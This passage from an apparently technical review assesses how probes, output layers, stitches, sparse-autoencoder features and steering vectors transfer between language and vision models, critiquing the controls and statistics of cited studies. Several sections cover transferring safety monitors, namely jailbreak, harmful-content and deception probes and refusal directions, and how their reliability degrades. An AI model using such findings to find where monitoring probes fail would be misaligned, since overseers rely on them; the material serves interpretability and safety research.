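Matches between vision and language models were much less precise. On average across 21 pairs of models, 15% of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one, which would be about 150 in a collection of 1,000. For CLIP, which was trained on paired images and captions, the share was 0.06%. The maps learned without pairs still sorted photographs into ten classes with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. When the images and captions came from different datasets, the share of wrong candidates that were closer rose only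 to 24%, so the method wasn't just recovering pairs already present in the data.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search directly for the transformation that best aligns two point clouds. They report that their method performs as well as supervised methods on word vectors and model stitching, using few or no paired examples.

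### Testing an unpaired match

The symmetry problem means that a good geometric fit isn't enough. A careful test has five steps:

1. Set aside some paired inputs and don't use them to fit the map, tune settings, decide when to stop or choose between runs.
2. Run a positive control. Split one model's vectors into two halves, apply a random rotation to one half, and try to recover it. If this fails, the cloud may be too symmetric or the sample too small.
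3. Run the method from many random starts and report all the results. Choosing the best run by its accuracy on known pairs would turn the test into a paired one.
4. Compare the rival solutions. Record each one's geometric cost and how often any two solutions match an input to the same target.
5. Score every solution on the hidden pairs, including near misses such as mirror images.

If two solutions fit about equally well but disagree on most inputs, the geometry hasn't determined the answer. Agreement between runs is reassuring but doesn't prove the match is right, since every run could produce the same wrong one.

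Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA explained 69% of the variance in how well their method worked across seven scientific domains, but computing CKA requires the hidden pairs. They know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

A few known pairs can also identify the right matching when the geometry allows several. In the square, one known pair reduces the eight matchings to two, and a second pair at a neighbouring corner leaves only the right one.

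## Testing whether one model's classifiers and output layers work on another

A component built for one space can fail on another even if the two spaces have a high similarity score, so the tester has to try moving components between models. A linear classifier is the easiest to move because it only has to separate a few classes. A language model's output layer has to choose the next token from tens of thousands, and a network's later layers have to continue a computation that another network started.

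### Designing a classifier test

In this test, model A supplies the classifier and model B supplies the vectors to classify:

1. Train a linear classifier on A's vectors for labelled examples. Its score on held-out examples in A is the source score.
2. Train another classifier on B's vectors for the same examples. Its held-out score is the native ceiling.
3. Fit a map from B's space to A's on general text, such as Wikipedia sentences, without any task labels.
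4. Map B's vectors for the held-out examples into A's space and run A's classifier on them unchanged. This gives the mapped score.
5. Scramble the pairs, refit the map and run A's classifier again. Repeat this many times to get a range of shuffled-map scores.
6. Report all of these next to the chance score.

The table shows how to read some possible results, with AUC as the score and 0.5 as chance.

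| Source score | Native ceiling | Mapped score | Shuffled-map scores | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.45–0.55 | The map carries the concept across |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.55 | Both models represent the concept, but the map loses most of it |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.55 | B barely represents the concept in a linear form |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30–0.70 | The map may do no better than a random direction |

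The result in the last row can happen when the two classes have very different average vectors. Almost any direction then separates them a little, and using a shuffled map is much like picking a direction at random.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* follows most of this design with three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment were transferred from each model to the other two. In all six transfers, they kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the receiving model. This is strong evidence of shared structure, because the maps between models were fitted on neutral text and the layers were less than halfway through each model.

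These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is. If the native AUC is 0.97 and the transferred probe keeps 85% of the part above 0.5, its AUC is 0.90. It ranks 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% for the native probe. When the researchers measured the separation between the classes in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it. AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off at which a probe flags an input. A map that shifts or shrinks the scores can leave A's cut-off in the wrong place, so accuracy at the original cut-off is worth reporting too.

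Without the score of a probe trained directly on the target model, it can be impossible to tell why a transferred probe fails. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* moved five probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without using any labels from Mistral. AUC was 0.97 for sentiment, 0.93 for toxicity, 0.82 for a general moderation label, 0.77 for harmful content and 0.67 for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training). With a randomly initialised network in place of Mistral, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.63. The jailbreaking probe had an AUC of 0.97 on Qwen, but the comparison doesn't include a jailbreaking probe trained on Mistral. The map between the models may have lost the concept, or Mistral may not represent it linearly.

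The maps in that test covered only the directions that a bank of 11 probes could read. In a related experiment, a map between the full spaces also transferred probes from outside the bank. A probe for privacy violations had an AUC of 0.93 on Mistral with the full map and 0.68 with the restricted one. The paper presents the full map's success as a hazard, because a user with no labels from Mistral can't tell which probes still work on it. But the result is encouraging as a test of whether the models share a space, because it means the shared structure isn't limited to the concepts in the bank.

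Surface baselines are useful here too. On one set of safety prompts, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words of each text, but their advantage was much smaller on another set. In *Rift* (2026), deception probes transferred between model families with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98, all highly significant in permutation tests. But the transfer was more fragile when the prompts were matched for length, and this control was inconclusive for Microsoft's Phi-3. Some of the success may therefore have come from how the prompts for lying and honesty were written.

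### When the map sees the task's own data

Fitting the map on the task's own texts, even without their labels, makes the test much easier to pass because the map only has to preserve the distinctions between classes, as the earlier film-review example showed.

Gorbett and Jana fitted maps in both directions between embedding models. The table shows the results for a classifier trained on vectors from a model based on Mistral-7B and then given mapped vectors from a Qwen model.

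| Task | Chance | Classifier on its own model's vectors | Qwen's vectors, map fitted on task texts | Qwen's vectors, map fitted on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 17% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 65.6% |
| Encyclopedia category | 7% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 79.6% |
| News topic | 25% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 71.4% |

With task texts, the classifier kept over 99% of its above-chance accuracy on all three tasks. With Wikipedia and film reviews, it kept 61% to 79%. The Wikipedia and film review results are much better evidence that the spaces correspond, although Gorbett and Jana don't report shuffled-map scores for either set of results.

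The general-text map would also be of limited practical use here. A new classifier trained on 128 labelled examples scored 82.2%, 93.2% and 86.5% on the three tasks, so anyone who can label that many texts would do better to train a classifier from scratch.

Even with task texts, the maps preserved the classifiers' decisions better than their confidence. Gorbett and Jana tested whether a classifier's confidence could distinguish the questions it was trained on from unrelated news articles. When they moved a question classifier from OpenAI's embedding model to Cohere's, its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.4%, but the AUC for detecting the unrelated texts fell from 0.954 to 0.802. A monitor that passes low-confidence cases to a human would need a separate test of its confidence.

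### Why tests on different models disagree

Smaller models have given much weaker results. A 2026 test compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from four families. The highest debiased CKA for any pair of layers from different families was about 0.2. This was highly significant in permutation tests but far below the 0.91 between two Llama models.

The test then fitted a map between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 10,000 general texts. Transferred classifiers were 71% accurate at telling whether a news story was about sport and 64% accurate on toxicity, but near chance on sentiment. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the news task was 97%, close to a native classifier's 98.6%. These Llama models aren't independent, because Meta made both by pruning and distilling larger Llama models.

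Results from models in the same family are generally a poor guide to independently trained models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. The two models have separate weights but share a training corpus and tokenizer.

The tests between families differ in several ways at once:

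| Models | Layer | Text used to fit the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding models (Gorbett and Jana) | Last | The task's own texts | Over 99% of above-chance accuracy on three tasks |
| The same embedding models | Last | Wikipedia and film reviews | 61% to 79% on the same tasks |
| Chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) | About 44% of the way through | Wikipedia | 81% to 91% of above-chance AUC for truthfulness and sentiment |
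| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Roughly 70% to 80% of the way through | General web text | 71% accuracy on news, near chance on sentiment |

The choice of layer can't fully explain the results, because sentiment probes transferred well from the middle of the larger models. The type of model probably matters more. Embedding models group texts by meaning, which makes topics easy to separate. The larger chat models may also represent sentiment more clearly than the small ones, though no one has tested the same map and task across a range of sizes.

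The amount of data needed to fit a map can depend on the task. General text varies a lot in topic but less in sentiment, so a map fitted on it learns the directions for topic from fewer examples. A sentiment classifier may therefore fail to transfer because the map was fitted on too little text, or too little emotional text, even if the two models represent sentiment the same way.

The small-model test also shows signs of a technical problem. A map fitted on the news data scored 50%, compared with 71% for the general one, although fitting on the task's own texts should make the test easier. Gemma and Qwen also agreed on the next token only 10% of the time, which is surprisingly low for two competent language models and could mean that the test paired the wrong token positions. The near-chance result on sentiment is therefore weak evidence against a shared space, especially as the larger Gemma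 and Qwen models passed a similar test.

### Decoding one model through another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana also tested one language model's output layer on another model's vectors. They ran a prompt through model B, mapped its final vector into model A's space, and used A's output layer to choose the next token. They repeated this for each new token. Neither model needed further training.

Their first test used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They fitted the maps on 4,000 other MMLU questions.

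| Model that reads the question | Its own accuracy | Model that supplies the output layer | Its own accuracy | Mapped accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Llama-3-8B | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Gemma-3-270M | 22% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | Gemma-3-270M | 22% | 49% |
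| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | Llama-3-8B | 58% | 36% |

Accuracy after mapping depends on the model that processes the question. Qwen2.5-7B scores 68% or 69% through every output layer, including that of Gemma-3-270M, which on its own scores no better than chance. Qwen computes its answer before the map is applied, and the other model's output layer only converts that answer into a letter.

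Some algebra shows how little the output layer contributes. If h is B's final vector, W and b are the map, and U is A's output matrix, the token scores are

U(Wh + b) = (UW)h + Ub.

UW is just a new linear output layer for B. B's own output layer is also a linear function of h, so the map succeeds if UW behaves like B's output layer on the tokens that matter, which on MMLU are the four answer letters. A score of 69% therefore shows that the map can convert Qwen's choice of letter into a vector that Llama-3.2-1B's output layer decodes correctly. It isn't evidence that the two models represent history or chemistry in the same way.

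Small differences in the table aren't meaningful, because each score comes from only 100 questions. Even the ten-point loss from Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B may not be real, since the same combination scored 58% in another of Gorbett and Jana's experiments.

#### Writing whole answers

Generating free text is a harder test because the output layer has to choose from the whole vocabulary and one bad token can make the later ones worse. Gorbett and Jana tried 34 combinations of models on everyday instructions, such as listing the benefits of owning a pet. They fitted the maps on 4,000 examples from the same dataset, and two language models graded the answers from 1 to 10.

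Eleven combinations scored between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with roughly 6.5 to 7 for large models working normally. The combinations' answers were mostly readable but sometimes repeated words or became nonsensical. Gorbett and Jana describe these scores as keeping 60% to 70% of normal quality, but the scale starts at 1, so about half to two-thirds is a fairer estimate. Human raters gave the better combinations an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the better models on their own.

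Success depended strongly on whether the models split text into the same tokens. Across 23 combinations of larger models, the share of matching tokens had a correlation of 0.898 with answer quality. This makes sense because a final vector encodes a prediction of the next token. If the word "formula" starts with the token "form" in one model and "for" in the other, their final vectors have to encode different predictions even when both models expect that word.

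The correlation probably overstates the role of the tokenizer. All six listed failures with very low overlap used an output layer from one of two Gemma models or from Mistral-7B, so other features of these three models could be partly responsible. The score also depends on which model supplies the output layer. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 through Qwen2.5-14B's output layer, but Qwen2.5-14B scored only 1.86 through Mistral-Nemo's, although the token overlap is the same both ways.

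Small models failed even with identical tokenizers. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.83 through Llama-3-8B's output layer, although the same combination kept most of its accuracy on MMLU. MMLU only requires choosing one of four letters, which is a much weaker test than writing a paragraph.

#### Is the match confined to the last layers?

Gorbett and Jana repeated the MMLU test at different depths in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Maps between layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through gave 0% accuracy in both directions. At the last layer, accuracy was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. One layer earlier, it was 67% and 0%. They conclude that the models are linearly compatible only near the output.

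The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. As they describe it, they sent every mapped vector to the target's output layer, skipping the target's remaining layers. An output layer is trained on final-layer vectors, so it might produce nonsense from the target's own middle-layer vectors too. To find out whether the map was at fault, they would have to decode the target's own middle-layer vectors the same way, or feed the mapped vectors into the target's next layer.

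Gorbett and Jana also say that the maps for the middle layers fitted the training pairs to machine precision. This figure probably describes how accurately the software solved the regression equations. It can't be the ordinary prediction error, since a linear map with about 4,000 inputs can't exactly fit 1.55 million noisy pairs. The figure therefore doesn't show how similar the middle layers were.

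The probe results in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* show that linear maps can carry some concepts between middle layers. Gorbett and Jana found that mapping works only at the last one or two layers when the result goes directly into the output layer. Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect a match there, since it applies to final vectors.

### Model stitching

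Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced, uses more of the receiving model. A fitted map, called the stitch, feeds network A's activations into network B's later layers. Two groups developed the method into a measure of similarity in 2021.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different representations would fail to stitch. Many stitches succeeded, which they took as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), compared two ways to fit the stitch. Let a(x) and b(x) be the activations of networks A and B for an input x, T the stitch, and G the later layers of B.

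- **Direct matching** minimises the average of ‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖², so it tries to reproduce B's own activations.
- **Task-loss matching** minimises the errors in the final output G(T(a(x))), so the stitch can send activations anywhere that produces the right answer.

On one type of image classifier, task-loss matching reached nearly the full accuracy of the original network, while direct matching worked well at some layers but failed badly at several others. However, success with task-loss matching is weaker evidence of a shared representation space than success with direct matching, because task-loss matching can produce any activations that work for the task.

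Balogh and Jelasity (2024) demonstrated the problem in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They stitched layers within a single network and checked which layer appeared most similar to a given one. The correct answer is the layer itself. They also compared networks trained from different random starts, where the correct answer is the layer at the same position. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of layers that each method identified correctly.

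| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Different ResNets | Different transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated some other layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the activations produced by task-loss stitches from the network's normal ones. The stitches had produced unusual activations that happened to make B give the right answer. When direct matching led to high accuracy, its activations usually looked normal.

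### Stitching networks that have little in common

A stitch can succeed whenever the first network sorts its inputs into well-separated groups. If the groups' average activations are linearly independent, a linear stitch can map them to any targets. Training the stitch on the task loss can produce targets that make the second network output the right labels, regardless of what the first network used to form the groups.

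Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with two networks that use different information. One classified plain patches of colour, and the other classified greyscale handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network into the digit network, training the stitch to turn each colour into a digit label. The combined network was 100% accurate on the colour patches at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. The digit network was 99% accurate on digits.

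Stitching reached high accuracy without a first network. The researchers replaced its activations with random noise in separate clusters, one for each class, and stitched these into a classifier trained on ImageNet. The clusters contained no information about photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest joins, 97% at the next and 100% at all the later ones, compared with the classifier's normal 76%.

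In a more realistic case, they stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into one that recognises ten kinds of birdsong. Accuracy was only 15% at the earliest join but 88% at the join just before the final classifier, higher than the birdsong network's normal 78%. Under the usual interpretation of stitching, the networks would count as similar at that point.

These experiments depend on training the stitch with labels, and some redefine the task so that a picture of one thing counts as another. They don't show that a map fitted by direct matching on general text would connect unrelated language models. They do suggest a control for a classifier test, which is to replace B's vectors with random clusters, one per class, and fit the map on the task's texts. If A's classifier still works, the same success with B's real vectors shows only that B separates the classes. *Towards a Learning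 Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are incompatible, because it has so much freedom to fit a stitch that works. But Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good stitch. Training from several starting points and including a positive control make a failed test more convincing.

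#### Testing what each network ignores

Direct matching can also mislead. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained an image classifier on pictures with a small coloured pixel that indicated the class. They stitched it into a classifier trained on normal pictures, fitting the stitch on images with both the object and the pixel. Even with direct matching, the networks looked similar in their deep layers. The pixel and the object always indicated the same class, so a stitch could convert one network's pixel-based groups into the other's object-based groups.

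They exposed the difference by changing the images used to fit the stitch:

1. Take a normal training image and record the first network's activations at the join.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the first network's activations are almost the same as before.
3. Fit the stitch on these artificial images, using the second network's response to each one as the target.
4. Test the combination on normal images.

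If both networks rely on the same features, the second network should respond to the artificial image much as it does to the original. If the first network relies on the coloured pixel, the artificial image may contain the pixel but no recognisable object, so the second network's response will be wrong. The stitch then learns the wrong correspondence and fails on normal images. In the pixel experiment, agreement in the deep layers fell to chance level.

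This test may be too strict for someone who only wants to move a classifier from one model to another. It also reduced the measured similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, because ordinary image classifiers respond to artificial images in idiosyncratic ways. Two such networks could still agree on every image a user would supply. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check their method against. They tested only image classifiers, and the method would need changes for language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted gradually.

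## Testing whether features, steering directions and internal states transfer

Writing a transferred vector into a model is a harder test than applying a transferred classifier, because a layer can hold information that later layers ignore. The classifier only has to put mapped vectors on the right side of a boundary, while the written vector has to make the later layers do what the tester intends.

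The best direction for reading a concept can also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a concept adds 1 to a state's first coordinate or subtracts 1 from it, and unrelated noise n shifts both coordinates equally, so the state is (1 + n, n) or (−1 + n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and makes no mistakes. But adding (1, −1) to a state also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept never affects. The difference between the two class averages points along (1, 0), which is a better direction for changing the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a range of directions between these two kinds and found that the best ones for steering were closer to the difference of averages than the best ones for probing.

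Researchers steer a model by adding a steering vector v to its activations at some layer, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. They often compute v as the difference between average activations for two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a feature dictionary. Its encoder gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one input, and its decoder sums the features' directions, weighted by those strengths.

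A careful test of a steering vector has five steps:

1. Build the vector in model A and confirm that it changes A's behaviour.
2. Build another vector from model B's own activations. Its effect on B is the native ceiling.
3. Map A's vector into B, and add it at several strengths.
4. Repeat with random vectors from A sent through the same map, and with A's real vector sent through a map fitted on shuffled pairs.
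5. Measure any damage to B's other abilities as well as the intended change.

The random vectors should go through the map because its outputs tend to lie in directions where B's activations vary a lot. Random vectors drawn directly in B's space lie mostly outside those directions, so they may have less effect for that reason alone.

*VERS* (2026) maps a direction that shortens the output of a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model into three larger models. The mapped direction shortened the output of all three, while random directions sent through the same maps as a control lengthened it. In the two larger models where the comparison was run, the mapped direction also saved more tokens than a difference-of-means vector built from the model's own states, which saved about 26%. But the larger models already answered 97.8% to 99.2% of the questions correctly, so the questions were too easy to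 show whether shorter reasoning reduces accuracy. The models are also probably related, since their sizes match those of Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

### One rotation for a dictionary of features

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann tested whether an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M works on eight others that have the same architecture and training corpus but started from different random seeds. McCann applied the SAE to the other copies at seven points in the residual stream, before and after fitting one rotation for each pair of models at each point.

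| Measure | Without the rotation | With the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the SAE reconstructs | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Reconstruction is a weak test of whether features match, so the nearly complete success in the top row is weak evidence that they do. McCann also trained small transformers with 64-dimensional activations on a bracket-matching task. The SAE reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations but no other features. Activations from other copies of the small transformer scored only slightly better, at 97.6% to 99.0% after rotation.

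A dictionary can reconstruct any set of points that vary mostly along the directions it covers. A rotation that lines up the two models' highest-variance directions could therefore restore most of the score even if no individual feature matched. The lower two rows are more informative because they compare the strength of the same feature on the same text. They show that the rotation matches some features well and many others poorly.

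McCann describes fitting the rotation on one batch of activations and then scoring the rotated activations, without a separate test set. Overfitting is probably a minor problem, because the Pythia data contained 65,536 token vectors, or 128 for each of the model's 512 dimensions, and a rotation has much less freedom than a general linear map. Testing the rotation on new documents would take little compute and would show how much it overfits.

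Two of McCann's findings are hard to reconcile. Before any rotation, at least 99% of features in the intermediate layers had a counterpart in another copy's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. But the fitted rotations look uniformly random. If a random rotation separates two 512-dimensional spaces, matching features should be nearly perpendicular in the raw coordinates, and even the best of 4,096 candidates should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The dictionaries may all have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high cosines would not be evidence about the models. The random-looking rotations aren't evidence of a match either, because fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of vectors would also give a random-looking result.

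The evidence on steering is weaker still. McCann built three steering vectors in one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to other copies without rotating them. The vectors changed the other copies' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure used, KL divergence, gives only the size of a change, so the result could equally be random disruption. McCann says in the abstract that a rotation transfers steering vectors, but reports no test of rotated vectors in the paper. In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists better steering after rotation among the predictions still to be tested.

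In the bracket-matching models, a vector for nesting depth transferred without a map and had 1.02 times its original effect. These models shared frozen input and output weights, which fixed the direction for depth in all of them.

### Writing one model's state into another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tried to correct a small model's answers with a larger model's internal state. They paired five teachers of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four students of 1 to 3.8 billion, and fitted ridge maps from teacher to student on about 570 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then took the questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't. For each one, they mixed the mapped teacher state into the student's state at one layer:

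h ← (1 − α)h + α · (mapped teacher state).

The reported result for each pair is the best of 128 settings, which combine four layers in each model with eight values of α. The best setting corrected 14% to 50% of the student's wrong answers, depending on the pair, averaging 25.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average was 25.5%.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers an irrelevant vector would correct. The test includes only questions the student got wrong, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues fit a map on shuffled pairs, but they used it only to check R² and don't report injecting its output.

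Choosing the best of 128 settings also inflates the rate. Suppose 50 questions qualify and each setting has a 10% chance of correcting each question, whatever the injected vector contains. The best of 128 independent settings would then typically correct 11 questions, or 22%. The real settings are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the average.

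The arithmetic results give another reason to doubt that the mapped state contained the teacher's solution. The average correction rate was zero whenever α was 0.8 or higher, and the best α was almost always 0.25, the smallest value tested. If the mapped state had contained the solution, using mostly that state should have corrected at least some answers.

#### Why fit didn't predict correction

R² had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the correction rate. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the direction of the mapped vector matters more than the variance it explains. But the design gives a simpler reason not to expect a correlation. The map is trained to predict the student's own state for each question, so a perfect map would turn the teacher's state into the same state that led the student to the wrong answer, and injecting it would change nothing.

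Any correction has to come from the difference between the mapped state and the student's own. If the student usually agrees with the teacher, the map may learn what the student's state looks like when the student is right, and help by supplying a similar state when the student is wrong. But there is no reason for this benefit to rise steadily with R².

The best R² for each pair also varied little, from 0.62 to 0.68, which makes a correlation harder to detect. If the correlation was computed across the 20 pairs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.4.

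The paper gives several values for the fit on TruthfulQA. The average over all pairs and layers is about 0.50. When each pair uses its best layers, the fit ranges from 0.62 to 0.68. With both layers fixed three-quarters of the way through the models, the average is 0.343, which is the relevant baseline for the test of transfer between subjects.

#### The collapse between subjects

In that test, Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on 200 questions from one dataset and applied it to 100 from the other. The average R² fell to −3.83 when the maps were fitted on TruthfulQA and applied to GSM8K, and to −1.73 in the other direction. They interpret this as evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. The table gives the range of scores for each student across the five teachers.

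| Student | R² from TruthfulQA to GSM8K | R² from GSM8K to TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.39 to −2.85 | −1.08 to −1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.87 to −8.17 | −2.91 to −3.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −2.51 to −3.06 | −1.12 to −1.31 |
| Phi-3-mini | −1.81 to −1.93 | −1.49 to −1.67 |

The score depends heavily on the student but hardly at all on the teacher, which points to a different explanation. Suppose a map carries over nothing about the new questions and always predicts the student's average state for the old ones. Its R² on the new questions is then

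−(squared distance between the two averages) / (variance of the new states).

A student whose average state differs a lot between trivia questions and arithmetic problems will have a very negative R² with any teacher, because that difference depends only on the student. Orthogonal subspaces wouldn't produce such scores without this shift, because a map that could extract no signal from the new data would predict roughly a constant, and R² would be about 0 if that constant were the right average.

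The maps were also underdetermined. A ridge map fitted on 200 questions can capture at most 200 of the teacher's thousands of directions, and arithmetic problems may vary along others. Two further tests would show whether the subjects need different maps. The first would subtract each dataset's own average before scoring. The second would fit a single map on many questions from both datasets and check whether it does as well on each as a map fitted to that dataset alone.

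#### Replacing a whole state

Cárdenas Piepereit examined both similarity scores and behaviour for the same pairs of models. The similarity scores were themselves unreliable, because CKA and a Procrustes score were both far higher for untrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 than for the trained models (0.95 against about 0.11 for the Procrustes score).

In the retrieval test described earlier, a small neural network that mapped states between models was right 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. An untrained network was right 5% to 15% of the time, and mapping to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance (5%).

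The last test wrote the mapped state into the target model:

1. Run a question through the source model and map its state at a middle layer.
2. Give the target model only the prompt "Answer:", and replace its state at the last token with the mapped one.
3. Let the target model write 25 tokens.
4. Convert that text back into a vector, and check whether the nearest of 20 question vectors belongs to the source question.
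5. Repeat with the mapped state of a fixed wrong question as a control.

Cárdenas Piepereit set the criterion for success in advance and ran each of ten questions three times per model pair. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text matched the source question in 23.3% of trials, compared with 0% for the control (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). For the two pairs in which Mistral was the target, the rate was 0%, compared with 3.3% for the control.

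The positive result is seven successes in 30 trials. The significance test treats the trials as independent, although each question appears three times, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The resulting text was also only loosely related to the question. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation about the area of a triangle, and a state from a question about bicycle wheels led to text about animals' legs. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activation pattern transferred, not its meaning.

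The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret because the experiment had no native control. Such a control would write Mistral's own state for each question into the same position, to show whether the method can work on that model at all. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several other possible causes, including the choice of layer and the reduced numerical precision of the model's weights.

### Steering directions that transferred

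The strongest positive results come from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, by Murphy and Brostow. They computed a vector for each word from the model's derivatives instead of collecting activations. Let J be the average derivative of the final layer's state with respect to the state at an earlier layer, and let u be the vector that the output layer uses to score the word. The word's vector at the earlier layer is v = Jᵀu. To a first approximation, v is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, at that position or later.

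In one study, researchers used 17 language models from five families. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a rotation from one model's word vectors to the other's, using 6,000 words. They then steered the receiving model with the rotated vectors of 300 other words. Steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". To score the transfer, they therefore recorded how steering changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and compared this pattern with the one produced by the receiving model's own vector.

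With a rotation, the rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 near the end. Unrestricted ridge maps reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of their correlation at both depths. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs scored no higher than zero.

Some of this agreement comes from the output layers alone. A linear map fitted only on the output vectors u reached 0.68, so the earlier layers added little near the end of the network. The earlier layers mattered much more at 20% to 33% depth, where the scores were about 0.85 and 0.46. Steering between language models didn't require derivatives, since a rotation fitted on ordinary activations reached 0.81.

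Murphy and Brostow also moved word vectors between language models and models that process or generate images.

| Transfer | Measure | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector | Shuffled map or other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images | Reports the new object in the steered half of a photo | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model to SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% | At most 0.2% |
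| Language model to ImageNet classifier | Rise in the log-odds of the intended class | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet classifier to language model | Rise in the log-odds of the class name | 3.11 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

The Qwen3-VL test used a picture with a dog in each half. Adding the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the left half changed the model's answer about that half only. But both Qwen3-VL and CLIP, the source of SDXL's text encoders, were trained on images with text.

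The ImageNet classifiers are better evidence of independent convergence because they never processed text. The transfer worked for them, but imprecisely. The rotated vector had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and about two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

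#### Behaviours carried by anchors

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 anchor prompts to transfer directions for behaviours such as refusal and sentiment across five models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They described each model's direction by its cosines with that model's anchor vectors, averaged these descriptions over four models, and converted the average into a direction for the fifth.

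This method doesn't explicitly fit a map, but it uses one. Let Â_A and Â_B be matrices whose rows are the two models' anchor vectors, centred and scaled to length one. With a single source model, the new direction is

v_B = Â_Bᵀ Â_A v_A.

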